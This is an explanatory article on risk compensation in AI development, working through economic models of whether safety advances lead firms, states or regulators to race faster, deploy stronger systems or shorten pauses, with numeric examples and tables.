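Safety improvements start to help sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states are already deploying their strongest versions and can't respond by taking more risk, much like companies at the performance boundary. With e = 0.6, the improvement from 22% to 16% lowers the chance of disaster from 23.5% to 17.1%. But lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous at a given level of safety, so the greater benefit from safety research is not a reason to welcome hostility.

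With e = 0.3, making only full deployment safer can't bring the chance of disaster back down to 3.7%. In the model, full deployment is always riskier than the weaker version, so its risk stays above 5% and the states' total risk above about 5.4%. Making the weaker version safer as well would help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes work on less powerful versions so that states will use those instead, which resembles Trammell's advice to protect the system a company was going to deploy anyway. They also suggest sometimes waiting to share safety research on powerful weapons until it can reduce the risk substantially. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had avoided for fear of terrible mistakes but might start to use after partial advances in safety.

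The pattern holds in several variations, including races with more than two states and races in which a disaster mainly hurts the state that causes it. But the sharp jumps in risk arise partly because the model gives the states so few options. A company that can make its system slightly stronger or release it slightly earlier may respond more gradually. The model also fixes how fast states learn, so they can't respond to better safety by doing research faster, and "speed" here means deploying before the technology is well understood.

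### Slowing down only when the danger is high

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each change their speed of AI development at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm exceeds the level of capability that safety knowledge covers. Beyond that level, both firms face a hazard rate of disaster, which may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

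The firms race when the hazard is low and pace themselves when it is high, with the leader waiting for either safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh vary the hazard rather than study a particular safety technique, but a safeguard that made it less dangerous to get ahead of safety knowledge would lower that hazard.

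A simple example shows how a safeguard can lead firms to race. Suppose profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race, safety knowledge advances at half the firms' maximum speed, and the yearly chance of disaster (the hazard) is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety knowledge. If the firms keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 2% a year without any risk. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth, so it is better for both firms if the hazard is below 2%. At a hazard of 3%, they would do better to keep pace with safety knowledge, but a safeguard that cut the hazard to 1.5% would make racing the better choice. If they then started to race, the chance of disaster over 50 years would rise from zero to about 53%.

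Faster safety research has the opposite effect in this model. If safety knowledge advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed, the firms could grow by 3% a year without risk. Racing would add only 1 percentage point, which isn't worth a hazard of 1.5%. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder, although racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances at almost the maximum speed. A safety improvement that raises the level of capability firms can safely reach is therefore less likely to start a race than one that reduces the danger of going beyond that level.

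*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms. A firm that stops developing can't start again, and the other sees immediately that it has stopped. There is danger only while at least one firm is still developing. A firm gains from going further as long as the proportional increase in its profits is larger than the hazard. This sets an upper limit on how far the firms will go, and a lower hazard raises that limit.

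One of their examples gives enough detail to calculate the effect on total risk. The gain from pushing ahead is 0.8 per unit of time when the firms are level, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 as the technology advances. If both firms go to the limit, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.8, with a 78% chance of disaster by then. Halving the hazard at every level of technology would cut this chance to 53% if the firms stopped at the same point. But they would continue until the hazard again reached 0.8, which would raise the chance of disaster to 83%, an offset share of about 120%.

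Competition makes the race much more dangerous in this example, but the safety improvement would backfire even without it, much as it does for Trammell's single developer. If the firms always split the market evenly, the gain from pushing ahead is only 0.3, and halving the hazard still raises the chance of disaster from 22% to 39%.

The result is more hopeful in an example where each advance in technology adds less to profits than the one before and the hazard stays constant. The firms stop once the gain from going further falls to the level of the hazard. If that gain starts at 2 and the hazard is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the hazard would lower the chance to 29% if the firms didn't respond, but it falls only to 41% because they do, so their response offsets about 54% of the reduction. Competition therefore doesn't always cancel the safety gain, and the outcome depends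 heavily on how quickly the rewards from further progress diminish.

Lower danger can also make it harder for firms to trust each other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. With a hazard of 1 and their other settings, it can be in both firms' interest to race forever if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. By their formula, that threshold falls to 7 units at a hazard of 0.6. The firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and it gains less from getting the rival to stop when the technology is less dangerous.

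Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find a related pattern in the timing of deployment. Two firms can release their AI now or test it first and decide later, and the first to release gets a larger market share. If the technology is very likely to be unsafe, neither firm releases it early. At a somewhat lower risk, the firms release too little to maximise their joint profits, because each would like the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. At a still lower risk, they release too early. Safer technology can therefore cause what Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. They vary the chance that the technology is unsafe, but they compare the firms' choices with what would be best for both firms together, so this result doesn't give an offset share. Releasing a fairly safe product too early could still be less dangerous than cautiously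 releasing a very unsafe one.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI's arrival but lowers the risk of "doom" if it arrives.

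More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources also lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives, because each firm can increase both safety and speed, but they raise that risk when there are many firms. The effect on risk reverses at the same number of firms at which the firms themselves go from judging AGI worth having to judging it worse than not having it.

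Dziuda argues in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms may race towards something they expect to be bad for them because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. Suppose two firms are racing for a prize worth 3, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 10. A firm with an even chance of winning expects 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 10, or −0.8. If it dropped out while its rival carried on at the same risk, it would expect −2. So it stays in the race, even though both firms would be better off if neither raced.

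Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' findings concern the number of firms and the resources each firm has, so applying them to safety technology is an inference. A safety technique that needs less computing power frees some of it for other uses, which is like receiving extra resources. The findings suggest that a firm with few competitors would use part of the savings for more safety, while a firm with many might put so much into speed that the risk rises. But a better technique, unlike extra money alone, also makes each dollar of safety spending more effective, so the comparison could easily understate the technique's benefits.

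Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does vary the amount of safety work, in a race between three AI companies. The companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each company puts 50% of its computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety, and the race takes 18 months. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

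Competition for the prize is the main reason the companies in Gan's model go so fast. At racing speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole race) by 0.083. A company that wanted its profits sooner and bore only its own share of the danger, but didn't care about beating its rivals, would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075. The racing companies refuse the delay because they might lose their place in the market.

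In Gan's illustrative numbers, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, even though the companies would keep racing. Safety knowledge would grow about 1.6 times as fast. However, a rule that forces companies to do more safety work isn't the same as a discovery that they can use however they like. The race also leaves a lot of risk, since the chance of catastrophe would be only 4.1% if the companies followed a common limit on their pace.

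## The case that safety advances still lower risk on balance

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell guesses that added risk-taking usually offsets only part of a safety improvement, because researchers who measure attempts to make something safer usually find at least some benefit. He offers two explanations. One is that people are often already getting most of what an activity offers, so they have little reason to take more risk. The other is that those who do respond take a while to do it. Other writers add that much safety work gives developers reasons to be careful, and that customers may pay for safer products.

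### When the benefits of capability run out

Trammell's model produces such a large backfire partly because more capability always makes the developer better off. Suppose instead that a developer with k = 1 can gain nothing by going beyond C = 3, perhaps because stronger systems would cost more than they are worth. It still chooses C = S − 1, but it now stops at 3:

| S | C without a limit | Survival without a limit | C with a limit of 3 | Survival with a limit of 3 |
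|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 3 | 86% |

With the limit, survival falls until S reaches 4 and then rises. Until then, fear of a catastrophe determines how far the developer goes, so better safety makes it go further. Once S passes 4, the limit keeps the developer from going further, and better safety only makes the system less dangerous. The offset share is 178% if S rises from 2 to 4, 100% if it rises from 2 to 6, and 55% if it rises from 2 to 10. A small safety advance can therefore lower survival where a large one would raise it, although survival doesn't reach 95% until S is about 58.

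Trammell thinks aviation has followed a U-shaped curve. Early improvements led to more crashes because they got people to fly at all, but once planes were in wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. There was little to gain by trading that safety away. Trammell says that even if pilots flew as recklessly as they would if crashes didn't matter, passengers would get little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved on the safety video.

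The aviation example mixes two measures, since the early rise is in the number of crashes and the later fall is in crashes per flight. For catastrophic risk from AI, the total matters more. If companies deploy ten times as many systems, each one has to be roughly ten times safer to keep the total risk the same.

A fixed limit also makes the developer's response stop too suddenly, as Trammell recognises. He expects pilots would become at least a little more careless if planes became 1% safer. In practice, the benefits of extra capability usually diminish gradually. A developer near the limit would have to add a lot of capability, and probably a lot of danger, for a small gain. It therefore stops a bit short of the limit and moves a bit closer each time safety improves.

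Suppose instead that a system with capability c in the example is worth 3 × (1 − exp(−c)), which approaches 3 but never reaches it. Survival is exp(−c/S), and k is still 1. Survival then falls to a minimum of about 66% before rising to 72% at S = 4 and 81% at S = 10. The developer's response offsets about 42% of the direct benefit of raising S from 4 to 10, compared with none under the fixed limit.

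But the limit may be very high for AI. If it were 9 instead of 3, survival would keep falling until S reached 10 and wouldn't get back to 61% until S reached 18. The limit can also move. At S = 4, new technology that raises the limit from 3 to 9 makes no difference, because the developer doesn't want to go beyond 3 anyway. But if S then rises to 10, the developer goes to 9 and survival falls from 47% to 41%, whereas under the old limit it would have risen to 74%.

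Competition can increase how much a developer gains from making its AI more capable. Trammell contrasts flying with NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where driving a little faster can make a driver much more likely to win. AI companies in a close race may be more like NASCAR drivers than airline pilots, even if the extra capability is worth little to the public.

### Developers that are not holding back

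A reader of Trammell's post found it plausible that fear of a catastrophe would never hold AI developers back much, and that the world would go "full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". Such developers would have little caution to give up as safety improved, so safety work would reduce risk. This "meaningful restraint" objection applies even if the benefits of AI have no limit.

Suppose a developer ignores the danger and always builds the strongest system it can, at C = 3. Its chance of survival is 22% at S = 2, 47% at S = 4 and 74% at S = 10. Doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival by 25 percentage points for this reckless developer but lowers it by 13 points for the careful developer in the table. The reckless developer is never safer than the careful one, and it benefits more from the safety work because it started in much more danger.

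The reader accepted that safety work could do harm in one realistic scenario. Developers might become cautious in the future, but earlier safety research might reduce that caution by making them less worried. Trammell thought there was a good chance of this. He published *Notes on risk compensation* in May 2024, when he considered even the most advanced AI systems "neither very capable nor very dangerous". AI has become much more capable since, so his prediction now matters more than his description of AI in 2024.

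Safety research can help at first and do harm later. Suppose a developer with k = 1 deploys one system now and another in several years, judging each separately. The technology limits the first system to C = 0.5 and the second to C = 3. If S stays at 2, the developer builds the first system at its limit, with a 78% chance of survival, and keeps the second to C = 1, with a 61% chance. The chance of surviving both is 47%.

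Suppose early research raises S to 4. Survival with the first system rises to 88%, and a researcher who looked only at that system would find no offset. The developer then builds the second system at C = 3, where survival is 47%, and the chance of surviving both falls to 42%. If research continues and S reaches 10 before the second system arrives, the chance of surviving both is 65%. Whether the early research helps overall therefore depends partly on how much more research follows it.

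### The time before developers respond

A safety advance can do lasting good even if developers eventually offset all of it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a month, and a safeguard halves it for a year, until the company releases a stronger system that brings it back to 1%. The safeguard raises the chance of getting through that year without a catastrophe from 88.6% to 94.2%. This gain lasts because the monthly risk afterwards is the same as it would have been without the safeguard. If the stronger system raised the monthly risk to 1.2% instead, the extra risk would cancel the gain about two and a half years after the release.

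A lag also helps when safety keeps improving. Suppose S doubles every two years, there is no limit on C, and the developer with k = 1 always bases its choice on the value of S a year earlier:

| S | Survival if the developer responds at once | Survival if it is a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 81% |
| 4 | 47% | 63% |
| 8 | 42% | 56% |

The lag raises the chance of survival at every stage, but that chance still falls as safety improves, so a lag alone doesn't stop safety work from backfiring.

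The size of the benefit depends on how long developers take to respond, and AI companies may respond faster than drivers. Trammell suggests that drivers need time to realise that their cars are safer, perhaps by seeing fewer friends injured or by watching advertisements, and then more time to change their habits. Speed limits also take time to adjust. An AI company holding back a finished model because of one danger could release it within days of fixing the problem. A company could even respond in advance, by ordering chips for a stronger system because it expects researchers to solve a safety problem before the chips arrive.

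If the stronger system does arrive later, safety researchers have more time to prepare for it. In Gan's model of a race between AI companies, safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later level of capability, so companies in a slower race reach each level with more knowledge. But they also spend more months at each level, so delay lowers the total risk only if the added knowledge reduces the risk by more than the extra months increase it. For instance, if a company spends 18 months at some level instead of 12, the average monthly hazard there has to fall by more than a third for the delay to reduce the risk at that level.

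### Safety work that reveals danger

Some safety work doesn't directly make AI systems safer but can still affect deployment decisions. An evaluation, which tests what a system can do or how it behaves, may change only what people believe about the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers and regulators can base deployment decisions on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a bad test result can undermine it.

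The reader who raised the restraint objection thought that much other technical safety research has a similar effect, because it helps people agree on how dangerous AI is and how much various precautions help. Without such agreement, the developer that most underestimates the danger may be the one that goes ahead. Suppose five developers could each deploy a disastrous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one deploys it is 41%. If they all rely on one test that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance falls to 10%, although all five would then make the mistake together. Trammell replied that if most safety work is like this, concern about risk compensation is a reason to keep it that way.

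Better evidence can change what developers and safety researchers believe about risk but not what they want, so how much it helps depends on why they disagree. Another reader of Trammell's post thought the two groups want much the same things and mainly disagree about how dangerous AI is, in which case better evidence could settle much of the dispute. Trammell agreed that differing views of the danger might be the bigger cause of disagreement, but he thought their preferences differ too. He would expect someone who mostly wants amazing results in the next few decades to be more likely to work on capabilities than someone who cares about the whole future.

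Accurate information can also make a cautious developer less cautious. Suppose a developer with k = 1 thinks S is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. If it can't find out which, it chooses C = 0 because the risk isn't worth taking. With a perfect test, it would learn half the time that S is 2 and choose C = 1, which gives a 61% chance of survival. Its average chance of survival would therefore fall from 100% to 80%.

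The result reverses if the developer thinks S is equally likely to be 1 or 4. Without a test, it chooses a C of about 1.1, and the average chance of survival is 55%. A test would raise this to 74%, because half the time the developer would stop after seeing the result. Evaluations are therefore most likely to reduce risk when developers would otherwise go ahead without knowing the danger, which is roughly how the reader saw AI companies in 2024.

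Even an accurate warning helps only if the company acts on it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that companies can complete every safety process, including evaluations, and still drift towards failure without anyone being negligent or malicious. The argument draws on the organisational pattern behind three past technological disasters. This is a good reason not to treat a completed evaluation as proof of caution, but the paper doesn't measure how often AI companies disregard their own test results.

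### Customers who pay for safety

Companies may also keep a safety gain because their customers want it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to an AI model and several competing firms that build products with it. The firms could be travel agencies that use the model in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives someone unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can reduce such accidents by training the model further on its own data or by paying the provider for a safer one. The provider doesn't bear the losses from these accidents, but it can charge more for access to a safer model.

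Competition gives each agency a further reason to invest in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. Tsoy found that firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In an example calculated from Tsoy's formulas, five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the amount of safety training data halves the cost of accidents. Each firm then aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise total profit.

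Fiercer competition doesn't always increase safety, because it can shrink each firm's sales and profits and leave the firm with less to gain from preventing accidents. The provider may also invest too little in safety, because it pays for the work but recovers only part of the benefit through fees.

In Tsoy's model, a provider's safety work can crowd out the firms' own, but firms never cut theirs by more than the provider adds, so the provider's extra work doesn't make the product less safe. Suppose a firm wants safety training equivalent to 1,000 of its own examples. If the provider's work is worth 400 examples to the firm, the firm adds 600. If the provider's work becomes worth 700, the firm adds only 300, and the product is no safer than before. Once the provider's work is worth more than 1,000, the firm adds nothing and the total rises.

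Tsoy studies less serious errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result may not apply to catastrophes. An agency loses customers when they notice its chatbot's mistakes, but a catastrophe could mostly harm people who never bought the product, and might leave no market in which to punish the company. Tsoy's model also holds the AI's capability fixed, so the provider can't respond to a safety advance by building a more capable AI. Customers who value reliability might encourage that response, since a more reliable AI is useful for more tasks.

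Competition doesn't always make AI less safe, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change what companies do, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues. The outcome probably depends on whether a company gains more from being reliable or from being early. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though their choices also depended on what their opponents had just done. A company losing a race to build more capable AI might take similar risks even if its existing customers would pay for safety.

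### Safety work that is hard to offset

People who want to avoid risk compensation can choose safety work that gives developers little reason to deploy stronger systems. Trammell advises protecting systems that companies would deploy anyway, which in the best case can lead a developer to choose a weaker system. With k = 1 and S = 4, the developer chooses C = 3, which it values at 1.89, and has a 47% chance of survival. Suppose a new safeguard works only on systems up to C = 2, and raises survival at C = 2 from 61% to 75%. That system is now worth 2.25 to the developer, so it moves from C = 3 to C = 2. Its chance of survival rises from 47% to 75% entirely because it changes its behaviour, since the safeguard doesn't work at C = 3.

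Trammell expects such work to change behaviour most where k is high, because a developer that is fairly content without AI is more willing to give up capability for survival, and so responds more strongly when survival requires giving up less. But if a safeguard helps more the stronger the system is, a high k makes the offset worse, and the same work would be safer where k is low. Trammell also favours areas where developers would need a long time to add the capability that the safeguard makes attractive.

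Companies and their customers already have reasons to make systems close to deployment safer, so if outside researchers do part of that work, the companies may do less of it themselves, as the firms in Tsoy's model do. Trammell notes that safety work on stronger systems, which companies won't deploy for years, may displace less of the companies' own work, even though it gives developers more reason to build those systems.

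## Whether better safety technology shortens or lengthens the wait

A safety advance can change when people use AI as well as how capable they make it. A government that has been delaying AI might decide that it is now safe enough to use. But if safety research is progressing quickly, the government might prefer to wait longer, because another year of research would remove a lot of danger. Competition gives developers a separate reason to hurry, so this section first considers a society that can choose its own timing.

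### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. If humanity survives, people permanently keep the living standard they have reached.

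Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly 6 times a typical person's annual consumption. With δ = 1%, another year of running the AI gives each person a 1% chance of losing something worth 6 times their consumption, an average loss of 6% of consumption. The gain is 10% more consumption, so the AI is worth running. With δ = 2%, the average loss is 12%, so society never turns the AI on.

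As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more of it. Society stops when a year of life is worth g/δ times yearly consumption, where g is the growth rate, because the loss from another year of growth then equals the gain. At δ = 1%, society stops when the ratio is 10, while at δ = 0.5% it continues until the ratio is 20.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic ("log") utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Under what economists call a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Jones reports results for yearly risks of 2% and 1%, and his formula also gives the results for lower risks:

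| Yearly risk (δ) | Years of use, log utility | Total risk, log utility | Years of use, risk aversion 2 | Total risk, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |

With log utility, every safety improvement in the table raises the total risk. The society behaves like Trammell's single developer, with C = gT, S = g/δ and k = 6. Its total risk approaches 63% as the yearly risk δ approaches zero. Cutting δ from 1% to 0.5% would lower the total risk from 33% to 18% if society still stopped after 40 years. But society continues for 140 years, so the total risk rises to 50%, an offset share of about 217%.

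This is a poor guide to what people would do. After 140 years of 10% growth, they would be 1.2 million times richer than today, and log utility implies they would value the last doubling as much as the first.

With a risk aversion of 2, the same safety improvement still raises total risk, but only by about 1 percentage point, with an offset share of 142%. Cutting δ from 1% to 0.1% lowers total risk, with an offset share of 55%. Total risk peaks at about 5.4% when δ is near 0.6%, and δ has to fall below about 0.26% before total risk is lower than it was at 1%.

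The effect is smaller when people are more risk averse, because a modest rise in living standards is enough to make them cautious. People with log utility must become 1.2 million times richer before a year of life is worth 20 times their yearly consumption, while people with a risk aversion of 2 must become only three times richer. Halving the yearly risk therefore keeps the AI running for 6.5 more years with a risk aversion of 2, compared with 100 more years under log utility. Growth can also justify only a limited total risk at this level of risk aversion. If life today has a value of 6 on Jones's scale, unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7, so no amount of wealth justifies a total risk above one seventh, or about 14%.

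People might accept much more risk for a longer life. In a second model by Jones, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. With a risk aversion of 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI would also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the limit rises to 29%, because longer lives remain valuable as people get richer and extra consumption loses its value. A safeguard that cut the risk from 35% to 25% would then lead society to adopt the AI, raising the risk it faces from zero to 25%. If AI offered only growth, society would still reject it after the same safeguard, since 25% is above the 4.9% limit.

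The yearly risk at which people want to start also depends on how much they have to lose. By Jones's formula with a risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average US consumption would want to run the AI once δ fell below 4%, while someone with twice the average would wait until it fell below about 0.8%. The same safety advance could therefore lead a poor country to start running the AI while a rich one kept waiting.

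Jones's model has an important limitation for questions about timing, because all the growth and danger arrive at once. T therefore measures how far society goes, and nobody can learn anything by waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety work lowers the risk, and that his calculations would apply once the risk could fall no further. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, considers pauses. After an error in its calculations was corrected in 2025, it found that some pause was worthwhile in certain cases.

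### What a month of waiting is worth

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models safety research that continues while a company waits. The company goes through the same stretch of development as the three companies in Gan's race model, which takes 18 months at full speed. The hazard rate at any moment is:

(operating danger + step danger × speed) × exp(−S)

Operating danger comes from using the current system, and it adds up month by month. Step danger comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. S, the stock of safety knowledge, starts at zero, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of danger.

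The safety yield is how much a month of research adds to S when the company spends its usual 5% of computing power on safety. In Gan's scenario the yield is 0.086, so each month of research reduces all later hazard by about 8.3%. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so S would grow only 2.7 times as fast if the company spent all its computing power on safety.

A pause gives researchers time to make later systems safer, but the current system remains dangerous in the meantime. Gan combines the two effects in the value of a month:

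value of a month = learning per month × hazard still ahead − operating hazard while waiting

The hazard still ahead is the hazard rate summed over the rest of development. At the start it is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The first month of a pause is therefore worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, about 0.117. A 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, if the company then developed its systems as fast as it would have without the pause.

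Later pauses reduce the risk less. From month 15.9 onwards a pause raises it, because the current system is already very dangerous and little of the hazard is still to come.

These figures are scenario inputs, not estimates. The 75% and the 18 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the yield so that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40%, the group's figure for a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Treating that regime as a pause is Gan's assumption. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

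### Knowledge in hand and faster learning

Safety knowledge that a company already has reduces the benefit of waiting, because less danger remains for another month of research to remove. Suppose a breakthrough halves every hazard in Gan's scenario before the company starts, including both the hazard still ahead and the operating hazard. The first month of a pause is then worth 0.059 instead of 0.117.

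Faster learning during a pause has the opposite effect. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, S grows 2.16 times as fast, and the first month is worth 0.255. Going ahead immediately is as dangerous as before, but waiting removes more of that danger.

Suppose a regulator pauses development at the start and loses 1% of the value of AI for every month of delay. It ends the pause when another month would reduce cumulative hazard by less than 0.01. In Gan's scenario, it would wait about 29 months, and the total chance of catastrophe would be 13%. After the breakthrough that halves every hazard, it would wait only 21 months, and the chance would be 12%. If it still waited 29 months, the chance would be 7%, so ending the pause early offsets about 82% of the gain.

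Now suppose that research during the pause becomes more productive, while the risk of going ahead immediately stays at 75%:

| Learning during the pause, compared with Gan's scenario | Length of the pause | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as fast | No pause | 75% |
| One fifth as fast | 45 months | 51% |
| The same | 29 months | 13% |
| Twice as fast | 18 months | 7% |

When research is very slow, the regulator doesn't think a pause is worth the delay. Slightly faster research makes a long pause worthwhile. If research gets much faster, the pause shortens because the regulator needs fewer months to achieve the same protection. The risk falls throughout. Doubling the scenario's research rate has an offset of about 42%, because the regulator uses part of the improvement to shorten the pause.

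A discovery that makes safety research more productive would probably help during development as well as during a pause. Developers would then learn more without waiting, which leaves less danger for a pause to remove. Calculated from the full-speed risks that Gan reports, the first month of a pause is worth 0.115 at half the scenario's yield, 0.123 at three quarters, 0.117 at the scenario's own yield and 0.063 at twice that yield. If research achieves nothing, the month is worth slightly less than zero. Faster learning therefore strengthens the case for waiting when safety research is weak, but weakens it when the research is already working well.

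The three racing companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* respond in a similar way. Gan changes the yield there and works out how much of their computing power the companies would put into making AI more capable:

| Safety yield, compared with the scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 14.6 months | 89% |
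| 1 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 16.9 months | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 15.6 months | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 14.6 months | 44% |

When the yield rises from 0.75 to 1, the companies slow down, because a month of delay now reduces the hazard enough to outweigh the risk of losing ground to a rival. If they had kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 89% to 81%. Because they also slow down, it falls to 75%, which makes the offset share about −84%.

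The companies speed up when the yield is above 1, which offsets between 26% and 34% of the gain. Companies that agreed on a common pace would also speed up. If the yield rose by a quarter, they would finish in about 58 months instead of 69, and their risk would still fall from 5.8% to 4.9%.

Faster development after a safety advance doesn't prove that the advance backfired. In Gan's model, a higher yield makes the race both shorter and safer over most of the range. In Jones's model, by contrast, a society with log utility responds to a lower yearly risk by accepting so many more years of danger that its total risk rises. Much of the difference comes from Gan's assumption that all companies stop at the same level of capability, however soon they reach it. That assumption may not hold for real companies, which could use safer methods to build systems they would otherwise never have attempted.

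### When nobody knows how well safety research works

A regulator usually has to decide on a pause before it knows how productive the research will be. At the start of Gan's scenario, an unproductive pause adds little risk. If the regulator pauses development for 12 months and the research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 76%, because the first system is not very dangerous to operate. If the research is twice as productive as in the scenario, the chance falls to 17%. Leaving aside the other drawbacks of delay, a pause of one month is worthwhile even if researchers learn at only 2% of the scenario's rate.

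The same bet is a bad one near the end, when the operating hazard is about 0.6 a month. Pausing for the final month would add about a 44% chance of catastrophe during the pause alone. Gan's pause keeps the newest system in use, whereas a real company might be able to avoid this risk by going back to an older one, so late pauses may be less dangerous than these figures suggest.

If safety research doesn't work, slowing down throughout development is riskier than pausing at the start. Gan proves that when research produces no knowledge, a company that permanently cuts the share of computing power it devotes to capability raises the total risk, because it spends more time at every capability level, including the most dangerous ones. In the scenario, a cut that lengthens development from 18 months to 30 would add about 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

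A pause can help even if the company learns nothing during it, as long as the company keeps adding chips. With more computing power, it gets through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points for this reason. The result assumes that moving twice as fast exactly doubles each month's step danger. If sudden jumps in capability are more dangerous than that, catching up after a pause could increase the risk.

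Uncertainty matters more to a regulator that insists on a fixed level of safety. Gan considers a limit on the hazard rate about 57 times lower than the hazard of operating the final system without any safety knowledge. Reaching it takes 5.8 halvings. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the company would need at least 17 months. If research were half as productive as in the scenario, the minimum would be 34 months. Under this regulator, faster learning always allows an earlier finish.

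### Which advances justify moving sooner

A safety method that already works, and will keep working on stronger systems, is a good reason to shorten a delay, because much of the danger the delay would have removed is already gone. Someone who cares about both the benefits and the risks of AI should then be willing to go ahead earlier, although doing so uses up part of the safety gain.

A new method of safety research brings benefits only after people have used it. Suppose researchers discover how to automate the search for dangerous behaviour, but expect to need a year to run the search and fix what they find. If safety research had been making little progress until then, the discovery is a reason to wait for the results. If a company responds by releasing its next system right away, it takes on the added risk of an earlier release without most of the added safety.

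Safeguards for the system already in use can also justify a longer wait, because they lower the danger of operating it during a pause but do little about the danger ahead. At month 15.9 of Gan's scenario, another month of waiting removes as much hazard as it adds. If better security halved the danger of operating the current system, waiting longer would be worthwhile again. This is another advantage of the safeguards Trammell recommends for systems that companies would deploy anyway.

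Some research may need stronger systems to study. If the yield is constant and knowledge never goes out of date, the best time for a 12-month safety pause in Gan's scenario is at the start. If the yield instead triples over the course of development, and half of what researchers learn from the first system no longer applies to the last, the best time is around month 9. Pausing then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The small difference suggests that a regulator unsure when to pause would add little risk by pausing early, but could add much more by waiting too long.

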